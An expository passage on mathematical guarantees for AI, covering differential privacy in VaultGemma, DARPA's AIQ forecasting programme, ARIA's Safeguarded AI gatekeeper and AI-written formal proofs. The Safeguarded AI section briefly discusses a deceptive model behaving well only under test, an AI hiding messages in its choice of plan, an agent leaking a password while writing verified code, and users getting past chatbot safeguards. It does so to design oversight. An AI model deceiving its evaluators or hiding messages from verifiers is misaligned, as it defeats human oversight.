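Language models can reproduce passages from their training text, including personal information. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, reduces this risk by limiting how much any one record can affect the result of training. The first robustness certificates based on smoothing, by Lécuyer and colleagues, used inequalities from differential privacy, applying them to changes in an image instead of changes in a dataset.

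Training has to be random for the definition to make sense. A training procedure M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models,

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × (probability that M(D′) is in S) + δ

A small ε means the two datasets lead to nearly the same probability distribution over models, so nobody can learn much about the record from the model. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

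For ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a particular record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise that to at most 88 per cent. If the attacker's initial estimate was 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.7 per cent. The guarantee limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but does not make the attacker's task impossible. It also holds whatever people later do with the model, as long as they do not go back to the original data.

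### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

The standard method, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, modifies each step of gradient descent:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the slopes for each example separately, as a list with one number per weight.
3. If the list's length exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to C. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the lists, and add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation proportional to C to every entry.
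5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights as usual.

With clipping, one example can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Without clipping, an unusual example could have a slope so large that the noise would not hide its effect on the sum.

Training repeats this many thousands of times, and each update reveals a little more. The probability ratios multiply, so the values of ε add up. If each of 100,000 updates has an ε of 0.001, the total is 100, which guarantees nothing in practice. But that sum assumes that every update gives away as much as possible in the same direction. In fact, an update sometimes makes it look more likely that the record was in the data and sometimes less, and most of this cancels out. A theorem known as advanced composition uses this to show that the total after k updates is at most

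ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

where δ′ is a small addition to δ. With 100,000 updates and δ′ = 10⁻¹⁰, the total is about 2.2 instead of 100.

Random batches reduce the privacy loss further, because a record does not affect an update whose batch excludes it. Modern accounting programs track the full distribution of possible privacy loss numerically, which gives a lower total than a general formula.

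### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma team (2025) used this method to train a language model with 1 billion weights. At its release, it was the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Many developers apply differential privacy only when they adapt an existing model to new data. The team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised private details from its original training text.

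The training run shows why private training takes so much computation. The noise added to each weight's total slope had a standard deviation of 0.614 × C. Over a billion weights, that noise has a combined length of about 19,400 × C. With an ordinary batch of 1,000 sequences, the useful signal could be no longer than 1,000 × C, much smaller than the noise. VaultGemma's training therefore used batches of about 518,000 sequences, for 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips. The team chose these settings with a scaling law fitted to smaller private training runs, which predicted the final loss to within 1 per cent.

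The resulting model is much weaker than a non-private model of the same size. After comparing it with Gemma 3 1B and the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, the team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

| Test, score in per cent | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
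| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is newer and was trained with a different recipe, so privacy does not account for the whole difference. But some loss of factual knowledge follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a single sequence in the training data states a stranger's birthday, and a model trained without that sequence would guess the date correctly 1 time in 365. With ε = 2, a model trained with the sequence can give the right date at most 7.4 times as often, or about 2 per cent of the time. An ordinary model might memorise the date. For facts that appear only once, a private model must therefore either abstain or nearly always be wrong. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines this conflict.

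The team also tested directly for memorisation. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and compared each continuation with the next 50 tokens of the passage. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount. The test is a useful check on the software, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

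The guarantee protects sequences instead of people, which is narrower than "private" suggests. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the accounting treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies of a sequence, ε rises to 14, and the factor e^ε is about 1.2 million. The theorem gives practically no protection to someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages. That address is already public, but the same reasoning applies to a private letter that many sites have copied.

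### Two guarantees compared

The privacy proof uses only the clipping, the noise and the random choice of batches. It assumes nothing about what the text contains, how the network works or what attackers will try, so distribution shift cannot invalidate it. The engineer can set ε before training starts. If the program works as described, every model it produces has the guarantee.

A robustness certificate, in contrast, applies to a single input. The published accuracy figures measure how often a classifier's predictions on test images are certified, and they can fall when the images change. A certificate for a new photograph shows only that nearby images get the same label, which would be true even of a classifier that gave every image the same label, so it doesn't show that the label is right.

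Private training also requires someone to decide whether a record is a sequence, a document or everything one person has written. But that decision concerns the developer's own data, and the developer can protect a larger unit with better record-keeping, more noise and more computation. Nobody has a comparable way to list every change to a photograph or sentence that should not affect a classifier's output, so better proofs and faster computers alone will not make certified classifiers reliable.

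## DARPA's test of whether mathematics can predict model performance

People deciding whether to use a language model usually want to know how often it will succeed at tasks it hasn't been tested on, which is a broader forecast than a robustness certificate provides. In 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, launched a programme called Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) to find out whether mathematics can supply such forecasts. The programme is unrelated to the benchmarks that share its abbreviation.

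In its 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA hypothesized that mathematical methods, combined with better measurement and modelling, would make it possible to guarantee what an AI system can do. It added that no methods for giving such guarantees existed.

### Three levels and a 5 per cent target

DARPA divided the problem into three levels:

1. Specific problems. Researchers know how a model did on some questions and predict how it will do on others close to them.
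2. Classes of problems. Researchers predict how well a model handles a whole type of task, and what happens when a task combines several types.
3. Natural classes. Researchers start from a type of task and work out which model design suits it, ideally before anyone trains the model. One of DARPA's examples is whether Llama or Phi-2, two open language models, would be better at logical reasoning.

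Some teams derive the theory and others test it on full-size models. No organisation can do both, so theorists do not test their own theories. DARPA left the choice of mathematics open, but its suggestions included scaling laws, theories of how skills combine, and limits on how fast a network's output can change, which also serve as robustness certificates.

The programme has two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of model design. The test models are Llama and at least one other open model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion.

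For specific problems, the teams set aside some of the questions and predict the results on them from the results on the rest. The prediction should come within 5 per cent of the measured value. If a model scores 70 per cent on the questions set aside, the prediction has to lie between 66.5 and 73.5 per cent.

Meeting this target can be very easy. Suppose someone splits a benchmark at random into two halves of 1,400 questions each, and the model's accuracy is about 70 per cent. The scores on the two halves will differ by less than 3.5 points about 95 per cent of the time, so one half's score predicts the other's well enough without any theory. The target is harder to meet when the predictions concern single questions or small groups of them, or when the new questions differ systematically from the old ones.

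### Why an average does not carry over

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error on new questions only if they come from the same source as the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, showed that it is hard to sample from the same source again, even deliberately. They built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, taking photographs uploaded at around the same time to the same website, Flickr, and hiring workers on the same online platform to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran a wide range of existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new photographs.

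Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The classifier with the highest original score dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. Using the old score as a forecast would have overestimated the new score by almost 15 per cent, three times the error AIQ allows.

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes. Bad luck in drawing the new sample could account for only about one point. If years of tuning on the old test set had inflated the old scores, the newest models, which had benefited most from the tuning, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than older ones. The remaining possibility was a difference between the two sets of images. When the team kept only the easiest photographs from their pool of candidates, the classifiers recovered their original accuracy almost exactly. A seemingly minor decision about which photographs to keep had therefore changed accuracy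 by more than ten points.

The drop was also very regular. A straight line described it well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For the classifier above, the line predicts 71.8 per cent accuracy, well within 5 per cent of the true figure. But Recht and colleagues could fit the line only after testing many models on the new images. For CIFAR-10 they got a slope of 1.69 and an offset of −72.7, so the line for one benchmark can't be used for another. A theory of the kind DARPA wants would have to provide the line before anyone collected the new images.

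In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), Patrick Shafto, who manages AIQ, justified the programme partly by pointing to how language models are tested. He argued that we quiz AI systems as we would quiz a person, but have no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple rewording.

A longer quiz does not solve this problem, for reasons that Jo and Wilson (2026) explain in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. They treat the result on a question as a sum:

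result = ability on that question + effect of the wording + random error

The random errors cancel out over many questions. The wording effects would also cancel if each question appeared in many natural wordings, but a benchmark normally has one wording per question, and the same few people wrote them all. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly when they read like an exam and 60 per cent when they read like a hurried text message. A test with 10,000 exam-style questions gives 80 per cent, to within about a point. A million such questions would make that estimate more precise, but the model would still answer only 60 per cent of questions correctly for people who write hurried messages.

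Evaluators can reword each question several times. Jo and Wilson did this with seven open models, using rewordings from earlier research, and counted twenty versions of a question as a single question. They concede that no set of rewordings will match the full range of ways people write.

Performance on new tasks is harder still to forecast. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?*, had Claude estimate the accuracy of other AI systems from their names, a few public facts and some sample questions. On seven established benchmarks, the estimates accounted for 50 to 89 per cent of the differences between systems, but Claude's training data were recent enough that they may have covered those benchmarks and systems. On eight benchmarks released later, the estimates ranked the systems little better than their release dates did. The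 comparison is not quite fair, because Claude was given no sample questions for the newer benchmarks, but much of its apparent skill at prediction may have been knowledge of published results.

The choice of score can make a model look less predictable than it is. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, and DARPA cites a 2023 study in which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the scoring. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, raising the accuracy per token from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent raises the share of perfect answers from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. Scoring each token separately makes the trend smoother and easier to extrapolate, as with scaling laws for loss, but someone who needs the whole answer to be right still has to know the share of perfect answers.

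### What finite samples can reveal

Even if the test comes from the right source, sampling cannot measure some properties of a model. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) worked out which ones in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*. In their set-up, an evaluator receives two models and some real examples, such as documents, and has to name the better model. They call a measure of quality strongly evaluable if, given enough examples, the evaluator can almost always pick a model that is at most slightly worse than the other. The number of examples must be fixed in advance and be enough for every pair of models and every source of data. A measure is weakly evaluable if the evaluator can meet the same standard when the pick is also allowed to be worse by some constant factor.

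Simple yes-or-no properties are strongly evaluable. For example, the evaluator can check what share of real programs run without an error and compare it with the share among a model's programs. Any quantity with a fixed upper limit is also strongly evaluable. Without a limit, rare cases can dominate the average. If one reply in a million is a billion words long, such replies add 1,000 words to the average length, but a test with 10,000 replies will almost certainly include none of them.

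An evaluator may also want to apply many yes-or-no tests and judge each model by its worst mismatch with real data. This works if the collection of tests has a finite VC dimension, a measure from classical learning theory of how varied the tests are. If the dimension is infinite, as it is for all possible tests on an unlimited range of outputs, the evaluator can be sure only that the chosen model's worst mismatch is at most three times the better model's. If one model has a mismatch of 10 points and the other 30, the evaluator might choose the worse one. Aiyer and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this factor of three.

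The Kullback–Leibler divergence between real text and a model is not even weakly evaluable. A language model's expected loss equals that divergence plus a constant that depends only on the text, so the result bears directly on how language models are assessed. The proof uses two models that almost always produce the same output but differ on two rare answers, A and B. One model gives A a probability of one in a million and B practically none, and the other does the reverse. Whichever model matches the real data has a divergence of zero. If "practically none" means e^(−10,000,000), the other has a divergence of about 10 nats, which is very large. Yet with 10,000 examples there is a 99 per cent chance that neither rare answer appears, in which case the evaluator can only guess which model matches the data.

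Ignoring extreme cases does not always help. Suppose we measure the share of real text to which the model gives at most half the true probability. If one answer makes up 90 per cent of real text and the model gives it a probability of 45 per cent, all of that 90 per cent counts. If the answer's true share is 89.99 per cent and the model still gives it 45 per cent, none of it counts. Distinguishing the two cases would take millions of examples, and an even smaller difference in the true share would have the same effect.

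These are worst-case results, and developers can avoid the problem that rare answers cause. Lotfi and colleagues used smoothing that caps the loss on each token, so the average loss on documents of limited length is bounded and sampling can estimate it. Aiyer and colleagues also show that loss on held-out text can reliably rank models by another measure of mismatch if at least one of the models is very close to the real distribution.

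For AIQ, the theory implies that test results can reasonably support guarantees about success rates, but that guarantees about quantities that depend on very rare events need some further knowledge of the model. The theory does not help with rewordings or new tasks, because it assumes that the test examples come from the source the evaluator cares about.

### What a score is meant to measure

Forecasting results on a different kind of question requires an assumption that connects the old questions to the new ones. Jo and Wilson call this assumption a theory of capability, and complain that most evaluators never state theirs. Reporting plain accuracy, for instance, treats every question as equally informative. Jo and Wilson take several alternatives from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities.

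Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In its simplest form,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model with an ability of 1 has an 88 per cent chance of correctly answering an easy question with b = −1 and a 27 per cent chance with a hard one with b = 2. On a new test with equal numbers of both, it should score about 57 per cent. Experiments could refute this prediction. But making it requires knowing how difficult the new questions are, usually from other models' answers, and the formula assumes that questions which are hard for one model are hard for the rest.

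Cognitive diagnostic models instead list the skills each question requires. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills answers correctly except for occasional slips, and one who lacks either can only guess. This approach resembles DARPA's second level because it predicts how an AI model will do on a new combination of familiar skills. The prediction depends on having the right list of skills, and nobody knows whether a language model's abilities divide up as a person's do.

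In Jo and Wilson's experiment, item response theory ranked the models in much the same order as plain accuracy did. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower ability score on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. The results from two skill-based theories differed more. The models did badly at recommending films, and one theory could attribute this only to poor social reasoning. The other could also attribute it to a lack of world knowledge, so it gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning from the same answers.

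Jo and Wilson do not say which theory is right. They ask evaluators to publish a card stating what a higher score means, what structure they assume in the tasks, which sources of variation they considered, and whether the conclusions survive under another theory. They also discuss the opposing view that benchmarks should above all predict results in real use. On that view, evaluators could choose between the theories by testing which one best predicts performance on held-back tasks. Jo and Wilson's experiment compared interpretations of existing results, so it does not settle which theory predicts best, but AIQ's tests could.

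### Results so far

No results against the 5 per cent target are public. Timing may partly explain this. According to an award notice in SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), the research institute SRI International received its contract of about $1.8 million on 15 May 2025. If the 18-month first phase began around then, it ended only in November 2026.

The most direct account of progress is a keynote that Shafto gave in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In the abstract of *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto promises to take stock after one year and point out promising directions, but gives no figures. He writes that there is still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". The organisers of the workshop, ICML's *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), agreed that theoretical insights rarely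 inform benchmark design, and planned a checklist for benchmark designers and a set of challenge problems.

The programme's main testing software is MAGNET, the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit. The software company Kitware develops it and announced a $3.7 million contract in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). MAGNET is for testing claims about models, whereas most benchmarks test the models themselves. A theorist fills in an evaluation card with a claim and its assumptions, and the software runs experiments that could confirm or refute the claim. The claim might be that a certain formula can use a model's answers to 200 questions to predict its score on unseen ones to within 5 per cent.

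*MAGNET*, a paper for a December 2025 workshop, describes the software as a prototype and the paper itself as an early vision. Kitware's later post, *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), says that MAGNET tests theories at scale but names no theory that passed or failed. Both of Kitware's posts are a contractor's publicity for its own work, so they are better evidence of what the company is building than of how well the software works.

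Kitware also reports that Shafto's keynote covered using AI to translate theories into Lean, the proof-checking language. This can establish that a guarantee follows from its assumptions, but only experiments such as MAGNET's can show whether a real language model satisfies those assumptions.

Several research papers acknowledge AIQ funding. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses networks that process sequences using only linear steps, much as Saxe and colleagues did for layered networks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) is closer to the programme's aims. It examines how well a model learns from examples in its prompt, depending on how closely those examples match the tasks in its training.

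Other funded work treats models as black boxes and uses only their answers. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) sorts models into types, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) is about forecasting benchmark scores. A related paper, *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026), describes one way to make such forecasts. Researchers keep the answers and scores of models that have already taken the full benchmark, and the new model answers only some of the questions. The method represents each model as a point in a space with few dimensions, where models that give similar answers lie close together, and estimates the new model's score from the known scores of the older ones. This could make testing much cheaper. But the forecast is for the same benchmark that the older models took, so it would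 not have predicted the drop on the new ImageNet photographs.

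## Safeguarded AI: a British programme for mathematical assurance

DARPA's programme tests whether mathematics can forecast a model's performance. A British programme that began the same year had the stricter aim of proving that an AI system keeps the risk of harm below an agreed limit. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money, has backed it with £59 million, according to the programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA has since revised the programme to concentrate on proofs about software and other things that AI systems produce.

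### A gatekeeper for AI systems

The original design came from the programme's first director. David Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only after a proof that its actions are safe enough. The workflow has six steps:

1. Human experts, with help from AI models, write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, such as a power grid. People review every change to this world model.
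2. The people affected agree on a specification of acceptable outcomes. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. Developers train an AI system for the task, such as matching electricity supply to demand.
4. Another AI model searches for a proof that the trained system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows. Any counterexamples go back into the training.
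5. A simple program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The system may run only if the proof passes.
6. While the system runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. If they disagree, a simpler backup system can take over.

People have to trust the world model, the specification and the checker, but not the AI model that searches for the proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of how it was produced.

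### A battery that must not run empty

Suppose a hospital has a backup battery that holds ten units of energy, and an AI system controls its charging. According to the world model, the battery has at most a 0.2 probability of losing one unit in any hour. Otherwise it gains one, unless it is already full. The specification requires that a battery that starts the week full have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of running empty during the week.

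A barrier certificate can prove this. It is a function that gives every state a danger score, and here a suitable one is

B(x) = 4^(−x)

where x is the number of units left. An empty battery scores 1 and a full one about 0.000001. Between one and nine units, a gain divides the score by 4 and a loss multiplies it by 4. If the loss probability is 0.2, the score changes on average by a factor of

0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 4 = 1

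so it does not tend to rise. A full battery cannot gain, so the factor there is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which adds about 0.00000057 to the average score per hour. Over the 168 hours of a week, these additions come to at most 0.000096. With the starting score, the average score at the end of the week is at most 0.000097. If we keep the score at 1 once the battery has run empty, the probability of running empty cannot exceed this average, because the score is never negative. The controller therefore meets the specification.

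A few lines of arithmetic are enough to check the function, though finding it takes some ingenuity. The proof also holds if the loss probability is below 0.2, or if it varies from hour to hour but never exceeds that value, so the model need not be exact. But if the true probability is 0.3, the certificate no longer applies, and the equivalent calculation gives a limit of 1.4 per cent, nearly 150 times higher.

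A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate for stability, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles. If a controller halves a power grid's deviation from its target frequency every second, the square of the deviation falls to a quarter of its previous value each second, which proves that the grid returns to the target. Nobody can write such functions by hand for complicated systems with neural controllers. In the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann therefore favours training neural networks to act as certificates, which a small program can then check.

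The gatekeeper can also check each action separately. Suppose a second AI system proposes to sell some of the battery's energy. Before each sale, the verifier calculates whether the first controller could still take over safely. With seven units left, the risk of running empty in the next 24 hours is at most 0.000075, so the verifier allows the sale. With six left, the risk could exceed 1 in 10,000, so the verifier blocks it. This check doesn't require analysing the network that proposes the sales. But each sale carries its own risk, so a limit on risk for the whole day has to cover all the sales combined.

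### The argument for guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made the general case for such designs. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear plants, so their developers should have to show in numbers that the risk is acceptable.
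2. Tests alone cannot show this.
3. A guarantee about effects on the world requires a world model, a specification and a verifier.
4. Researchers can build all three well enough, increasingly with the help of AI.
5. The resulting systems can compete with AI that has no guarantees.

To support numerical standards, they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Max Tegmark, one of the authors, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, suggesting that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) points out that engineers' calculations about real structures are estimates, not guarantees.

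The case against relying on tests is strong. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. The critics mostly dispute the claim that researchers can build the alternative.

### Errors in the world model

Dickson objects that a proof concerns symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out failures from programming errors, but it did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has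 to show that the model matches reality. He would rather examine the threats directly.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. A proof about the model also holds for the world if the model allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for some things that couldn't. The battery model does this by giving the loss probability as "at most 0.2". Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are explicit.

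It is harder to establish that a model really is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple correction: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With hourly steps and an ε of 1 in 1,000, this is only about 85 per cent for a week. To keep the added risk below 1 in 10,000, ε would have to be about 6 in 10 million. Nobody could establish such a small error rate without extensive measurements, so the guarantee still depends partly on the kind of evidence that is insufficient according to the argument.

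### Harm and human behaviour

A specification also has to define harm. Even "misinformation" has no exact definition, because an authentic photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Developers can use a measurable substitute, but an AI system that searches hard for ways to satisfy it may find harmful ones.

Ammann answers that a specification need not describe everything people value and can instead list the states that a particular system must avoid, such as an empty battery. This works well for power grids, but the dispute over synthetic DNA shows its drawbacks elsewhere. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann thinks it would be enough to prove that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell,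 although this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, proposes a list of permitted sequences, so that one only has to prove that a DNA synthesis machine makes nothing else. That is much easier to prove, but a safety board would have to decide which sequences are harmless without a proof.

Proofs about people's behaviour are the most difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model should list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and that the proof should cover every possibility. But if the battery model lets a technician disconnect the battery at any moment, no controller can meet the specification. Allowing people more freedom in a model therefore reduces what can be proved. Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what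 particular individuals do.

One commenter on Ammann's post, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, complains that advocates use well-understood, closed settings to argue that rigorous guarantees are feasible, but argue that they are important because current or near-future AI needs them. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications could together protect critical infrastructure. That is a good reason to fund the work, but the paper makes a stronger claim, presenting guarantees as a general approach to making advanced AI safe.

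### Large networks and hidden messages

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. The largest network in the 2025 and 2026 verification competitions had 138 million weights. He adds that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real network.

Checking the system's proposals instead of its network avoids this problem, as in the example of energy sales. But if many plans satisfy the specification, a dangerous AI could use its choice among them to send a hidden message. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the right answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where that is impractical, the verifier could limit how much information the choice can convey.

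### The revision

The original thesis also depended on governments and companies choosing gatekeepers over unrestricted AI. Dalrymple hoped rivals would agree to this if it could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted ones.

ARIA gave up parts of this plan in stages. It had intended to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, which would adapt AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that meet specifications. The agency stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of these abilities anyway. He also says he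 had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications, which were meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chatbot. ARIA says progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director.

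In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirms that the £18 million has gone to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. The modelling and proof tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. One planned component is a database that can require a proof before it stores a new statement, so that every stored theorem is true if the checker and its axioms are sound. Other tools will help people write and review specifications.

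The first application is cybersecurity, where AI is making attacks easier and verification already has a good record. In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified software, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Dalrymple would prefer to demonstrate a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires but now use the internet. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build verified components and others to run adversarial tests.

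The revision shifts the proofs from an AI system's effects on the world, as in the battery certificate, to finished programs such as a firewall. A proof about a firewall is equally valid whether a person, an honest AI or a deceptive one wrote the code, but it does not limit what else the AI does. An agent could write a verified firewall and leak a password while doing so. Ammann therefore lists as an open question how far the programme depends on well-behaved AI models. She has kept physical control systems, with monitors and backups, as a later goal.

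The change brings the programme closer to its critics' views, though ARIA does not attribute it to them. Dickson had recommended continuing to verify the code that AI systems and infrastructure run on. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of AI-written verified software, though he says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

### What AI-written proofs cover

Until recently, verifying software took so much expert labour that it was practical for few projects. Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In *Prediction* (2025), Martin Kleppmann argued that language models suit this work unusually well, because a proof checker catches their mistakes and makes them try again. In an early test described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that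 Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human to manage the project.

By October 2026 the scale was very different. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The starting point was fuzzing, a kind of testing in which a program feeds a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input could make them fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope:

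- **Programs.** The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries.
- **Property.** Each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).
- **Inputs.** The result holds for every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million of these, so no amount of testing could cover them.
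- **Environment.** The proofs concern compiled code in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

The proofs do not cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, or versions compiled for other kinds of processor. They also do not show that a library gives the right answers, so a program that decompresses a file incorrectly without crashing still satisfies the theorem. The proof for seL4 established that the code does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable. According to *Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, Claude did prove a result of this stronger kind for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, showing that it conforms to its published standard. Claude also found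 and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

All three parts of the original design appear in this work. The world model describes the processor and operating system, the specification rules out crashes, and the verifier is the proof checker Rocq. The approach succeeds here because a processor, unlike people or viruses, follows exact published rules. The results also support ARIA's decision to cancel its machine-learning work, since a company developed the ability to write such proofs without the £18 million.

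Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to check that each theorem states what they meant. The cryptography company Succinct had this problem when it used Claude to verify the mathematics behind its system VEIL. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the work took only one to two times as long as writing the original paper and uncovered a real bug. But one theorem was weaker than the paper's claim because of a mistake in the part that the proof checker does not verify. A proof checker cannot detect such a mistake, because the weaker theorem is also true. Succinct found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people review the work, and such tools are now a main part of ARIA's programme.

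## The case for public money: how funders justify foundational research

ARIA is one of several public bodies that fund theoretical work on AI. Others give grants to universities and explain their reasons in their calls for proposals. Some of those reasons look weaker now that AI systems prove major theorems themselves.

### What the programmes pay for

The main American programme belongs to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research outside medicine. Its call for proposals, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), offers up to $8.5 million a year for up to 15 new awards, each worth between $0.5 million and $1.5 million over three years. If NSF makes all 15, the average award is about $567,000, near the minimum. That comes to $189,000 a year, enough to pay one or two junior researchers, though each team has to combine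 several kinds of expertise.

Each team must address at least one technical obstacle and say what it will do if its approach fails. NSF's examples of worthwhile topics include double descent, training dynamics, and how transformers learn from examples in a prompt. Company employees cannot hold senior roles in a project.

NSF set three annual deadlines for proposals, the last on 9 October 2026. It usually takes about six months to decide, so it will probably choose the final winners in 2027. All awards depend on the agency's budget. The Trump administration proposed cutting it to $3.9 billion for 2026, less than half the previous level, but Congress approved about $8.75 billion. The programme accounts for roughly 0.1 per cent of that.

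In 2020 NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private charity, jointly funded two research collaborations on the theory of deep learning. Peter Bartlett, whose work on benign overfitting appeared earlier, led one. NSF credits this and other past programmes with important advances, but still describes the mathematical foundation of AI as "surprisingly limited".

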